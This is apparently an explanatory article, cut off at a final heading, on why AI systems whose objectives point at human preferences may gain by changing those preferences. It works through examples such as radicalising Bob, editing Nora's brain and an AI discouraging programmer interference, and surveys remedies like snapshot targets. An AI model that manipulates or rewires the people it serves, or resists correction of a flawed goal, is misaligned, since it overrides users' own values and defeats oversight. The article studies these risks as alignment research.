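# AI incentives to reshape the people whose preferences it serves

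## Objectives that point at people instead of listing what they want

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that chooses its own actions needs an objective, a quantity its actions should maximize. A programmer can write a chess program's objective, winning, in one line, but nobody knows how to write one for a general assistant. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people want, have therefore often proposed an objective that refers to people, roughly "do what these people want", where the AI has to find out what that is.

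Unlike a list of goals, such an objective refers to something the AI can change. People's preferences already shift with what they read, whom they talk to and what drugs they take. A capable AI could shift them in the same ways, and perhaps later through gene editing, brain implants or uploading (running a working copy of a person's mind on a computer). If the objective counts whatever people want afterwards, the AI can raise its score by making people easier to satisfy as well as by serving them better.

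### Why designers avoid writing the values down

A *preference* is a ranking of one outcome above another, such as tea above coffee. The literature also uses the word for moral convictions and life plans. A *utility function* expresses such rankings as numbers, such as 0.8 for tea and 0.3 for coffee. A *reward function* also assigns numbers, but step by step as things happen, much as a fitness app awards points for each walk. An *optimizer* is a system that searches the available options for the one with the highest number. For example, a satnav that gives faster routes higher scores and ignores road conditions will send a driver down a rutted farm track to save two minutes.

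Writing down human values invites the same mistake on a larger scale. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that no reward function can include and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat, and that nobody knows what the right ones are (Quanta Magazine, *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem*, 2020). *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) illustrates the problem with a genie that enforces any moral theory it is given, literally and throughout the universe. If the theory is "maximize pleasure", the genie fills space with tiny digital minds, each repeating one pleasant experience forever. If it is "minimize suffering", the genie painlessly kills everyone. These outcomes are so extreme because the genie is all-powerful, but the satnav example shows that a far weaker optimizer can also sacrifice whatever its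 designers left out.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) argues against giving a machine a fixed list of human values. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and a machine given only the ten most important would disregard all the others. It might, for instance, keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. The designers could also be wrong about their moral principles. People alive today remember segregated buses, and later generations may find some present custom just as shocking. A fixed list would preserve the opinions of whoever wrote it, whereas an objective that refers to people leaves them room to learn better. That openness is a large part of the appeal, but it also creates a problem, because people's wants also change for reasons other than moral growth.

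If designers cannot state human values, a machine might be able to learn them, an approach usually called *value learning*. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (Hibbard, 2012) suggests that statistical methods might learn values as they learned translation, where programs trained on large samples of real language did better than programs built on rules that expert linguists wrote by hand. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes a strong version, in which the AI infers an explicit utility function from human behavior and then maximizes it, in the hope of doing better for people than they could do for themselves.

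### What a value pointer has to fix

The *value pointer* is the part of an AI's objective that specifies whose preferences count and where to find them, without stating what the preferences are. A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* argued that specifying it takes more than a short instruction, because the designers still have to define what "the human" is and how to interpret the data about that human, and they can get either wrong.

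The people a value pointer picks out are its *reference group*. For a household assistant, this might be two parents and a child but not the lodger. Hibbard's imagined agent used an explicit list of the humans alive when it began to act, while Yudkowsky's proposal covered humankind. In both cases, someone has to decide what happens when people are born or die, and whether a person with a heavily altered brain, or an upload, still belongs to the group.

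An objective that points at people's preferences must also specify which time's preferences count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells the assistant to forget that and order fast food. Under a *snapshot target*, which scores every future by the preferences people had at one fixed time (here, the day of the first request), the assistant refuses. Under a *following target*, which scores each moment by the preferences people have at that moment, whatever caused them, it places the order. Neither answer is plainly wrong, since refusing honors a resolution Alice made with exactly this temptation in mind, while ordering the food respects her current choice as an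 adult.

Carroll and colleagues then consider an assistant rewarded in training for Alice's future satisfaction. Suppose soothing her worries about health raises that satisfaction more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. The best policy is then to calm her worries and keep supplying burgers. Alice ends up truly satisfied and approves of how she got there, but the Alice who made the first request might be horrified by the outcome. The two Alices now differ partly because of the assistant's influence, and not only because time has passed, which complicates the question of which one it should serve.

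Standard decision theory gives little guidance here. Its usual frameworks deal with uncertainty about facts and assume that values stay fixed, as *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) points out.

Last, the pointer must include a method for working out people's preferences. The obvious method is to watch their behavior, but many different goals fit the same actions. Another is to ask them, and Hibbard's agent would put its questions to a detailed model of each person. Yudkowsky's method departs further from what people say and do. It uses their *extrapolated volition*, which is what they would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more as they wish to be. For example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Somebody who knows this and hands him box A has done what he said without helping him. Fred would immediately agree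 to take box B if he heard the facts, and Yudkowsky calls this a short-distance extrapolation. At long distance, present-day Fred may not understand the extrapolated wish at all.

Extrapolating a person's preferences still requires choosing a date to start from, and Fred's preferences before an AI has influenced him may extrapolate to something quite different from his preferences afterward. Even ordinary reading might have this effect. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, participants worried that people could settle on different life goals depending on which of two convincing moral arguments they heard. An AI that chooses which arguments people hear would then have some influence over where their extrapolation ends up.

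### Where the worry first appeared

Yudkowsky (2008) gave a clear early statement of the problem in an August blog post, *Morality as Fixed Computation*. He imagined an AI with the principle "Do what I want" that scores one point for each unit of a good the programmer weakly desires and two for each unit of a good the programmer strongly desires. Twenty units of a weakly desired good X would score 20, and 30 units of a strongly desired good Y would score 60. If X is hard to obtain and Y is iron atoms, which are very stable, the highest-scoring plan is to alter the programmer to crave iron and then supply it.

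Yudkowsky considers the obvious repairs. Designers could cap the score, but the AI would still benefit from making the programmer want something it could obtain with near certainty. They could forbid the AI to modify the programmer, but talking to a person modifies them, so the AI could no longer talk to the programmer. If they banned particular methods, the AI would search for indirect ones. Yudkowsky traces the fault to the question the AI has to answer, and compares two calculators. When someone presses 2 + 3, an ordinary calculator computes the sum. The defective one computes "what does this calculator output when you press 2 + 3?", so any answer it gives is correct. An AI that determines what people want and then checks only whether they have it resembles the defective calculator.

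Readers raised two points that later work has not resolved. One reader asked whether the AI should work out humanity's values once, at the start, or keep recalibrating as humanity changes, and what it should do if somebody had meanwhile reprogrammed everyone to enjoy murder. Another doubted that people refuse to make their own desires easier to satisfy, since some take up ascetic philosophies to do exactly that, and few would turn down a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. A third replied that such people change their means and keep their deeper ends. That seems right about the juice but is less convincing about the ascetic, who may well be trying to change an end. If so, the fault in the iron example must be partly that the programmer never chose the new desire, and not only that it is easier to satisfy.

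In 2012, Muehlhauser and Helm considered a machine that maximizes the satisfaction of human desires. They argued that it could probably score higher by rewiring people to be fully satisfied while lying quietly on the ground than by building a worldwide utopia around their present preferences. Rewiring, they reasoned, would remove two obstacles. A single person's preferences often contradict one another, so no possible world satisfies them all, and different people's preferences conflict.

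Hibbard reached the same place from the mathematics of learning agents. Let an agent learn a model of every person, ask each modeled person to rate their recent experience between 0 and 1, and maximize the average. The agent, Hibbard wrote, "will be motivated to modify the utility functions" of each human so that they are easier to maximize. (Hibbard's remedy was a form of snapshot target.)

"Motivated" has a narrow meaning here. The same paper states that an agent of this kind has no drives apart from its utility function. It has only that function and a model of the world, and it takes whichever actions score highest. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) similarly defines a trained system as having an incentive for a behavior when that behavior increases the reward it receives in training. The argument therefore requires only that altering people scores well, not that the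 AI resents them or plots against them.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *User maximization*, argued that an AI's incentive to change its user depends on whether the user's instructions are a variable in the formula it maximizes. Suppose an AI chooses whatever policy maximizes the probability that the user's instructions are carried out. If the instructions are a constant set outside the formula, the AI can raise that probability only by carrying them out. If they are a variable inside it, the AI can also raise the probability by getting the user to give easier instructions. In that case, Yudkowsky wrote, "you've just told the AI to optimize the user." Similarly, a builder whose bonus depends on the share of jobs finished on time may earn more by talking customers into smaller jobs.

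Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* brought the worry to a wider public. It recommends machines whose only objective is to realize human preferences, and which start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behavior. This objective is a value pointer. The book also warns against the temptation to use AI to engineer the preferences themselves, as Hibbard (2019) recounts in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*. An essay on the book, *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, repeats Russell's question of whether it could ever make sense for someone who prefers A to B to choose to become someone who prefers B to A. It is hard to see why it would, judged by the preferences the person has when choosing. These early arguments all concern imagined agents, and none is based on an experiment.

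### Two neighboring problems

This problem is easy to confuse with *reward tampering*, in which an AI interferes with the process that produces its own reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes three ways an agent can get more reward without doing the intended task: it can rewrite the program that computes its reward, corrupt the feedback from which that program learns, or feed the program false information about the world. The paper compares this to rats that could press a button to stimulate the brain's pleasure center through an electrode, and did so until they forgot to eat and sleep.

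The boundary is blurred, though. Everitt and colleagues mention Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms alter users' emotional state to get more "likes". They count this as tampering if it is true and the intended task was to serve useful content. That classification depends largely on the intended task. If the designers had instead asked for a feed that gives users whatever they like at the time, the feed could alter its users and still do exactly what they asked, with every part of the reward process working. Protecting the reward program from interference would not help, because nothing would have interfered with it.

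The other related problem is that an AI can misread what people want. *The Pointers Problem* describes an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world low when the pictures include mass graves, but doesn't notice the killings in worlds where no picture shows them. The AI concludes that people prefer genocides to be hidden. The person's preferences haven't changed; the AI is wrong about them, and better evidence would help. Better evidence wouldn't fix an AI that reads people's preferences correctly and then changes them. It could make the problem worse, because a more accurate model of people is also a better guide to what would change them. Telling Alice that a burger is healthier than it is gives her a false belief, but she still wants to be healthy. Persuading her that health hardly matters removes that wish, and an AI with a target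 that follows her wishes would then report, accurately, that she is getting what she wants.

Researchers and philosophers have given four main answers to which preferences the AI should follow. It could follow the preferences people had at the start, or the ones they have at each moment. It could count only changes that were free of manipulation or that people endorse. Or it could keep following people's preferences as they change, but be designed so that it has no reason to influence them. Researchers also disagree about whether an edited, enhanced or uploaded person still belongs to the group whose preferences count, and about whether AI systems trained in practice learn to change people at all.

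## Why it can pay an AI to change the people it serves

The story of the programmer altered to crave iron shows that an AI can gain by changing the people it serves. But altering someone takes time, and people usually dislike it while it is happening, so the AI's score tends to fall before it rises. Carroll and colleagues built a model for calculating whether the later rise makes up for the fall.

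### A model in which preferences can change

Their model extends the *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical description of a system that acts step by step. A Markov decision process has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that scores every step. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. The reward function stays fixed. That suits chess, where a win is worth as much on move 40 as on move 1, but it doesn't suit Alice, whose preferences about burgers can change.

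The changing-reward model, which Carroll and colleagues call a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the outside world, such as what is in Alice's fridge.
- Θ, the possible *cognitive states* of the person. A cognitive state, written θ, covers anything in the person that affects how she rates events, including her preferences, beliefs and moods.
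- A, the actions open to the AI.
- T, the transition rule. Given the present world state, cognitive state and action, it gives the probability of each possible next world state and next cognitive state.
- A family of reward functions R(θ; s, a, s′), one for each cognitive state. Each scores the step in which the AI takes action a and the world moves from state s to state s′.

The transition function T includes the AI's influence on the person, because an action can change the person as well as the world. Since there is a family of reward functions rather than a single one, the same burger can get a high reward under one version of Alice's preferences and a low reward under another.

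"Cognitive state" is deliberately broad. Carroll and colleagues treat a person's reward function at a given moment as whatever the best available learning method would infer about her then. Someone who has just eaten breakfast will rate a second breakfast poorly, and the method may not be able to tell a full stomach from a change of taste. This gives the AI many things to act on. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that hunger and arousal alter people's impatience and their judgment of risk, and that scarcity pulls choices toward immediate relief. Wording can also affect choices. People favor a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though the odds are identical. An AI could use any of these influences without changing what a person would call her values.

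The model doesn't determine which cognitive state should score each step, so the designer has to choose. Carroll and colleagues compare eight choices. The one that matters here is the following target, which they call the real-time reward objective:

Total = R(θ₀; s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(θ₁; s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(θ₂; s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The sum is the AI's total score over H steps, where H is called the *horizon*. Each step adds one term, the score given by the person as she is at that step.

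Influence also needs a definition, since people change anyway. Carroll and colleagues measure it against the inaction baseline, the way the person's cognitive states would have developed had the AI done nothing. A policy influences her if it makes any other course of development more or less likely than inaction would. An objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy does this. In symbols, for every best policy π:

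P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction)

An AI has no influence incentive under this definition if at least one of its best policies lets the person's preferences develop as they otherwise would. But the definition does include side effects. For example, if an AI's score depends only on how random its actions are, its best policy might still change how people's preferences develop. That would count as an influence incentive even though changing people adds nothing to the score.

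### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example in Carroll and colleagues' paper, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI can show him some or do nothing. If it shows him some, he is a believer at the next step. If it does nothing, he goes back to his natural state, or stays in it.

In his natural state, Bob gives inaction +10 and conspiracy material −100. As a believer, he gives the material +100 and inaction −100. Suppose he starts in his natural state and the AI has a following target. Over one step, influence scores −100 and inaction scores 10. Over two steps, influence scores −100 + 100 = 0 and inaction scores 20. Influence scores higher from three steps onward, with −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 against 30 at three steps and 100H − 200 against 10H at H steps.

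With a following target, the original Bob scores only the first of those steps, and the changed Bob scores the other two. If the original Bob scored all three, the conspiracy plan would get −300.

Defenders of the following target can reply that the numbers must be wrong. If Bob would truly hate to become a believer, his −100 ought to be much lower, and lower still when more of his life is at stake. Carroll and colleagues answer that this lets one Bob outweigh the other by adjusting his scores. The believer could then raise his own scores, and the two could go on like this forever. That is a good answer to tactical scoring, but Bob might also sincerely care what sort of person he becomes, and the model has no direct way to record that preference. Its reward functions score what happens in the world, not a move from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

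An influence incentive is not always bad. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. When she is tired, she doesn't want the nudge. Once she is energized, she wants the trainer to nudge her even on days when she will be tired. Her scores are identical to Bob's, and so is the best plan under a following target, but many people would think better of the trainer than of the AI that radicalizes Bob. The model leaves out whatever makes the difference, so an optimizer working from the model alone can't take it into account.

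### When a later gain outweighs the cost

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result (Theorem 1). If a person, once changed, can yield a higher average score per step than she ever could unchanged, then an AI with a following target and a long enough horizon has an incentive to change her.

To put this in symbols, let θ₁ be the person's original cognitive state and θ₂ the altered one. Let s₀ be the starting state of the world and s′ its state just after the influence. Write r̄ for the average score per step over an endless run. The condition is that some policy π satisfies

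r̄(π, s′, θ₂) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₁) > ε

Here ε is positive, and the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never alter the person. If the condition holds and H is large enough, every best policy alters her.

The proof compares two totals. Suppose the AI takes the quickest route to a point where it can alter the person, alters her, and then follows π. The AI may lose many points on the route, but the route takes a fixed number of steps and the loss occurs only once. Afterward, the AI's advantage grows by more than ε per step on average. If the AI loses 1,000 points on the route and then gains an advantage of one point per step, it recovers the loss in about 1,000 steps and is ahead from then on.

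The theorem needs strong assumptions. There must be finitely many states and actions, and each action's outcome must be known with certainty. The person can have only two reward functions, and once she has the second she can never return to the first. Bob doesn't meet the last condition, because he recovers whenever the AI stops, but calculating his case directly gives the same result. Real people don't meet most of the other conditions either, so for them the theorem gives a reason to expect the incentive but doesn't prove it exists. The theorem also doesn't specify how long is long enough, and it describes the best plan, which an AI that is still learning how people respond may never find.

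The average gain must also last. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, inaction earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence is the better plan only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. Over 15 steps it earns 19 points in total, compared with 15 for inaction, but over 16 steps it earns 15 compared with 16, so an AI that planned further ahead would leave this person alone.

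A short horizon isn't reliably safe either. Clickbait brings an immediate reward but loses the reader's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further may not. But Carroll and colleagues warn that lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait could make it worthwhile for the system to foster an addiction, which takes longer to produce a reward.

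### A physical edit in numbers

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an AI serves Nora, who rates her satisfaction between 0 and 1 each year. She wants a publisher for her novels and a quiet house in the middle of a city. These are hard to provide, so even with good service she rates each year 0.6. The AI could instead edit her brain so that she is content with things that are easy to supply. She would be ill and angry during the year of the edit and rate it 0, but she would rate every later year 0.95.

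After one year, the total is 0 with the edit and 0.60 without it. After two years, the edit is still behind, at 0.95 to 1.20. It is ahead after three years, at 1.90 to 1.80, and after ten, at 8.55 to 6.00. Theorem 1 applies if the edit is permanent, since the edit yields 0.35 more per year in the long run.

More generally, let q be the yearly score from ordinary service, e the yearly score after the edit, and c any extra one-off deduction for making the edit. Over n years, the edit scores e(n − 1) − c and ordinary service scores qn. If e is greater than q, the edit scores higher once n exceeds (e + c) / (e − q). Otherwise, it never does.

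| Change to Nora's case | Shortest horizon at which the edit wins |
|---|---|
| None | 3 years |
| Extra one-off cost of 1 | 6 years |
| Extra one-off cost of 10 | 32 years |
| Ordinary service yields 0.8 | 7 years |
| Ordinary service yields 0.9 | 20 years |
| Ordinary service yields 0.95 or more | Never |
| The edit costs a further 0.2 in every later year | 6 years |
| The edit costs a further 0.35 in every later year | Never |

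A one-time penalty delays the AI's incentive to edit Nora but doesn't remove it. To protect her from an AI that plans 50 years ahead, a single penalty would have to reach 16.55 points, more than sixteen years of perfect satisfaction. A recurring penalty works much better. If Nora's resentment lasted and took 0.35 points off every later year, the edit would never be worthwhile for the AI, but the AI would then have a reason to edit out the resentment too.

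Caring less about the future removes the AI's incentive to make the edit only if it cares much less. If the AI plans over an endless future and gives each year a fixed fraction of the previous year's weight, it still does better by making the edit unless that fraction is below about 0.63.

Improving ordinary service is hard to rely on as a remedy, though it looks like the most attractive one. An AI that already scores 0.95 by serving Nora in the ordinary way has nothing to gain from this edit. But conflicts among preferences hold down the score from ordinary service, and rewiring would remove those conflicts. Progress that makes an AI better at finding publishers may also make it better at editing brains, which would raise e and lower c.

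### Why protecting its own goal doesn't protect people

According to a well-known argument, a capable AI will keep its goal as it is. An AI whose goal is to win at chess would predict that it would win fewer games if it rewrote itself to pursue something else, so it would leave its goal alone. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) derives a version of this argument mathematically and links it to earlier work by Omohundro and Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", a hypothetical program that can rewrite any part of itself, may change its utility function only after proving that the change is useful by the standards of the current one. This argument doesn't show that an AI built to serve human preferences would also protect those preferences from change.

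Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed that the argument depends on how an agent judges the future. Their example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug that lets it set its utility function to 1, whatever happens on the board. If the agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment, exploiting the bug is an optimal plan. If it scores the whole future by its present utility function, and foresees that its rewritten self would play worse, it leaves the function alone. An agent that can't foresee the effects of rewriting itself is indifferent to doing so, and could wreck its program by accident.

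Suppose, then, that Nora's AI is the careful kind, which foresees the results of its actions and scores the future by its present goal. Its goal is to give her, each year, what she wants that year. Editing her changes what she wants but not the AI's goal, and by that goal the edit is a success. In the same way, a company with a policy of paying the legal minimum wage can lobby to cut the minimum and then pay its staff less without changing its policy.

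Everitt and colleagues point out a gap of this kind in their own result. It gives the chess agent a reason not to rewrite its utility function, but it doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chessboard program so that it reports wins that never happened. The utility function would stay the same, but its input would be corrupted. When an AI's objective contains a value pointer, people's brains are part of that input. A following target scores each moment by the preferences Nora has at that moment, much as the bug-exploiting chess agent scores each moment by the utility function it has then.

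Goal preservation can make matters worse. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent that protects its utility function will also resist designers who want to correct a mistake in it. If the mistake is a target that follows people's preferences as they change, the AI has a reason to keep it.

An AI can also have this incentive when its score doesn't depend on anyone's satisfaction. Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that if any step toward an AI's goal goes through its users or programmers, the AI has a reason to shape them by default. For example, an AI that would do its job better after upgrading itself has a reason to make its programmers less likely to interfere.

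### What people would be changed into

If the AI chooses what Nora will want, the obvious choice is something plentiful and easy to provide. If she rates things from 0 to 1, the AI would do best by making her rate everything 1. Her ratings would then match the utility function the chess agent gives itself through the bug.

But "easier to satisfy" has no fixed meaning until someone decides how to compare one set of preferences with another. The numbers in a utility function are partly a matter of convention. Multiplying them all by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change any choice the person would make, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the weather. As long as the person's preferences stay the same, the designer can use whichever version is convenient.

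Once the AI can change the person, the convention starts to affect what the AI does. If we divide the believing Bob's scores by 20, he gives conspiracy material +5 and inaction −5, but he still wants exactly the same things. Over H steps, however, influence now earns 5(H − 1) − 100 and inaction earns 10H. Influence earns less for every H, so the AI no longer has an incentive to change him. A designer could restore the incentive by multiplying the scores by 20 again.

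Carroll and colleagues give a starker example, in which an AI scores higher by influencing a person even though both the original and the altered self would prefer that it do nothing. The original self rates inaction 5 and influence 0, while the altered self rates them 25 and 20. Over three steps, doing nothing totals 15. Influencing the person twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the altered self gives everything a higher rating. Subtracting 20 from each of the altered self's ratings removes the incentive. There may be some case for the change if the higher ratings reflect a truly happier person, but if they come from the way a learning method happened to set its scale, the AI would be altering someone for an arbitrary reason.

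A designer could impose a common scale, for instance by scoring each possible self's best outcome as 1 and its worst as 0. This makes scores comparable across selves, but it also favors turning people into selves whose best outcome is easy to provide.

The dependence on scale suggests a way to detect manipulation. One can rewrite the AI's objective with different but equivalent scales for the preferences people might have, then check whether the AI would now steer people toward different preferences. If people's preferences develop without the AI's interference, the rewriting should make no difference. If the AI would turn people into fanatics devoted to whichever single aim scores highest, the rewriting should make a large difference, such as people craving iron under one scale and sand under another.

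This test would miss an AI that turns people into yes-men, who adopt whatever aim it proposes. Yes-men are useful under almost any scale, since the AI can wait to see which aim scores best and then suggest it. They are also less risky, because a population of iron fanatics becomes a liability if iron runs short, while yes-men can switch to sand. The AI would therefore produce yes-men under many versions of its objective, and that consistency would look like honest learning. Asking the yes-men whether they approve of the change wouldn't help, since they would agree to that too.

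*Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing a 2020 paper on the pitfalls of learning a reward function while acting, warns that even an AI that starts with a prior and updates it on evidence can have ways to manipulate the learning process. This is partly because the designers must specify how facts about the world bear on facts about preferences, and the AI can affect the facts about the world.

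### What physical means add

Words can change people a lot, but usually within limits, because people argue back, hear from others and forget. Kanwal and Tran describe abstract values such as security and benevolence as relatively persistent, and report that making a choice changes a person's preferences mostly when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. Religions and governments have tried for centuries to make people more honest or chaste, with mixed results. Harsher methods, such as terror, systematic lying and crippling guilt, tend to leave damage that others can see.

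Drugs, gene editing and implants act on the brain itself, so they could change a person's preferences without an argument that the person might reject. An uploaded mind would be even more exposed, because it is software that an AI with access could alter directly. Upbringing and culture can produce only some of the preferences a brain could hold, whereas physical methods are limited only by technology and physics and might produce preferences that no human has ever had. Nobody can yet edit an adult's preferences nearly as precisely as Nora's case requires, so for now an AI would have to rely mainly on persuasion and on influencing people's moods.

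The two kinds of influence also differ in how much reward the AI gives up at first and in how long they last. Suppose Nora's AI could talk her into slightly easier tastes, giving up 0.05 of reward in the first year and getting 0.7 a year after that. With a horizon of two or three years, talking is the best plan. Over three years it earns 1.95, against 1.90 for the edit and 1.80 for leaving her alone. From four years on, the edit is best, earning 2.85 over four years against 2.65 for talking. These totals assume that the persuasion never wears off. If it does, the AI has to repeat it, and the edit compares even better. A permanent edit also meets the no-return condition of Theorem 1, unlike Bob's case.

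One edit can remove the penalty for later ones. The original Nora is furious about the first edit, so that year scores 0. If that edit also leaves her relaxed about being edited, the second carries no such penalty. An edit made before birth may carry none even the first time, since there is no earlier self to object. A rule against harming people might stop an AI from terrorizing them but still allow an edit that changes only what they care about and leaves their memory, reasoning and mood intact.

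Some changes of this sort would be popular. Suppose a tendency to callous violence turned out to be largely genetic, and most people wanted it edited out of the next generation. An AI that did so would gain twice, once by giving the majority what it asked for and again because the next generation's preferences would clash less. But the second gain would be just as large for any other minority, even a peaceful one, whose wishes were equally hard to reconcile with everyone else's.

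## First view: judge by people as they were at the start

With a following target, editing Nora's brain raises the AI's score because the edited Nora's preferences determine the score afterward. A snapshot target instead scores every later year by the preferences Nora had when the AI started up, even in years when she no longer thinks as she did then.

### Why changing people stops paying directly

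Carroll and colleagues call this the initial-reward objective. In the notation of their model, it is

Total = R(θ₀; s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(θ₀; s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(θ₀; s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Every term here uses θ₀, whereas the following target used θ₀, θ₁ and θ₂ in successive terms. Changing θ₁ or θ₂ therefore doesn't affect the total unless it also changes what happens in the world. Suppose the original Nora rates a year in which she has no publisher but is content with very little at 0.2. The edit then earns 0 in the first year and 0.2 in each later year, compared with 0.6 a year for ordinary service, so it isn't worthwhile over any horizon.

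A snapshot also removes the scale problem, at least for one person. Multiplying the believing Bob's scores by 20 could give the AI a reason to change him, because the AI was adding up scores from two different Bobs. If one Bob does all the scoring, multiplying his scores by 20 multiplies every plan's total by 20, so the same plan is still best.

The diagrams that Everitt and colleagues use for reward tampering, in which an arrow means that one thing can affect another, make the argument more general. An agent can gain by influencing something only if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. Under a following target, an arrow runs directly from people's later preferences to the reward. The snapshot removes that arrow but leaves a longer chain: people's later preferences affect their actions, their actions change the world, and the reward depends on how the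 world rates by their original preferences. Several objections to the snapshot depend on this longer chain.

### Hibbard's two-stage agent

Hibbard's 2012 paper works out a snapshot design in detail. Hibbard argues that an AI needs great learning ability to learn human values accurately, but an AI that powerful is safe only if it has already learned them. To avoid this circularity, the design divides the work between two agents.

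The first agent only learns. It watches the world for a period that the designers set, then reports a single program that models what it saw, including a model of every person. It chooses the program q that maximizes

P(history | q) × 4^(−length of q in bits)

The first factor is the probability that the program gives to the observed history. The second favors short programs, since each extra bit divides the result by four. To be accurate, the model needs data on how people respond to an AI's actions, but this agent isn't allowed to act. Hibbard proposes having many separate, human-level AI systems talk with people in its place while it observes. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) adds that each surrogate talks with only one person and never with another surrogate, so none can build a model of society.

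Hibbard proves that the first agent will report its model accurately and do nothing else. The quantity it maximizes depends only on the program and on past history, which no report can change. The agent also makes no predictions, so it can't account for what people will do with the report. The proof doesn't cover the surrogates, whose safety Hibbard assumes.

The second agent acts in the world, and it needs a number for how good each possible future would be. Hibbard's first version is the one that gives the agent a reason to make people easier to please, because it averages the ratings, from 0 to 1, that the modeled people in each future give their own lives:

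Flawed score = average of u(person in the future; her life in the future)

The repaired version changes who answers:

Repaired score = average of f(u(person at launch; her life in the future))

The agent computes it by running two copies of its model, one stopped at launch and the other at the future being rated. It turns that future into an interactive simulation, and Nora as she was at launch explores the simulation briefly before giving her rating. The launch-date Nora remains the judge no matter what the agent later does to the real Nora.

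The function f rises steeply at first and then flattens, so the agent gains more by helping people who are badly off. Hibbard doesn't specify f, but the square root has this shape. Raising someone from 0.04 to 0.16 then adds 0.2 to the sum, while raising someone from 0.64 to 0.81 adds only 0.1. Hibbard also considers scoring each future by its least satisfied person, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. He rejects this partly because a single person whom nothing can console could keep the whole score low.

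The average covers only the people on the designers' launch-date list. Without that list, the agent could raise the average by creating people. If ten people rate their lives 0.6, adding 90 newcomers who rate everything 1 would lift the average from 0.6 to 0.96. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 1 works a little like "one person, one vote", because nobody can gain influence by claiming stronger feelings.

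Hibbard acknowledges that the launch-date Nora looks at a future without living in it, that human values may not be consistent enough to form a utility function, and that there is no proof that the second agent avoids all unintended behavior. The calculation is finite but far too large to carry out. Hibbard argues that the agent would not cause human extinction, because every sane person would rate extinction close to zero. This argument holds only if the agent can predict which of its actions would cause extinction.

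### Other ways to fix the starting point

Judging an AI by people's preferences at launch relies only on what those people knew then. Extrapolated volition, meaning what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, could correct for this while still starting from people as they were at launch. The designers would fix, at launch, whose wishes the AI extrapolates and what condition those people were in. If the AI later edited Fred or created a million contented newcomers, the result would stay the same, because the extrapolation would still start from the original Fred and his contemporaries. But the result could go well beyond Fred's opinions at launch.

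Carroll and colleagues class Yudkowsky's proposal as a "privileged reward", meaning that one chosen reward function scores everything. They object that somebody has to decide which reward function is the right one. The proposal also looks hard to carry out. It includes what people would want if they had grown up further together, so the AI has to predict how a whole culture would develop, and small errors grow with time. The AI's own future discoveries would also shape the culture, and it can't predict those in detail without making them first. The AI may not be able to work out what Fred's civilization would want after another thousand years, even though working out that Fred would want box B looks feasible. Yudkowsky meant the method to start a process, not to serve as a permanent rule.

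Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, proposes that the AI use cause and effect to identify the people as they were at the start. Kosoy first called this PreDCA, for "precursor detection, classification and assistance". In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*, Kosoy (2023) renames it Physicalist Superimitation and describes it as a hypothesized protocol for learning a user's values and acting on them.

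The AI begins by looking for agents in its model of the universe. A program counts as an agent to the extent that it achieves some fairly simple goal better than random behavior would, so finding an agent also means finding its probable utility function. The AI then looks for its *precursors*, the agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. The engineer who pressed the start button is a precursor, but someone born afterward isn't, nor is a puppet that the AI builds and labels "user". Last, the AI picks out the humans among its precursors and maximizes a combination of the utility functions they had before it existed. If it later edits the engineer's brain, it still uses the engineer's original utility function.

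Many people pass this test, including the engineer's grandmother and a large number of people who died centuries ago, because they too could have prevented the AI. Kosoy has suggested narrowing the group to the nearest precursor, roughly the one with the most direct two-way contact with the AI. Separating humans from other precursors would require a classifier that nobody has yet designed. In 2023, Kosoy was fairly optimistic about the research program behind the proposal but wrote that most of the work remained to be done. Even a finished version would be rigid, because once the AI was confident that it had identified its precursors and their goals, it would defer to living people only as far as those goals required.

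### The would-be poet

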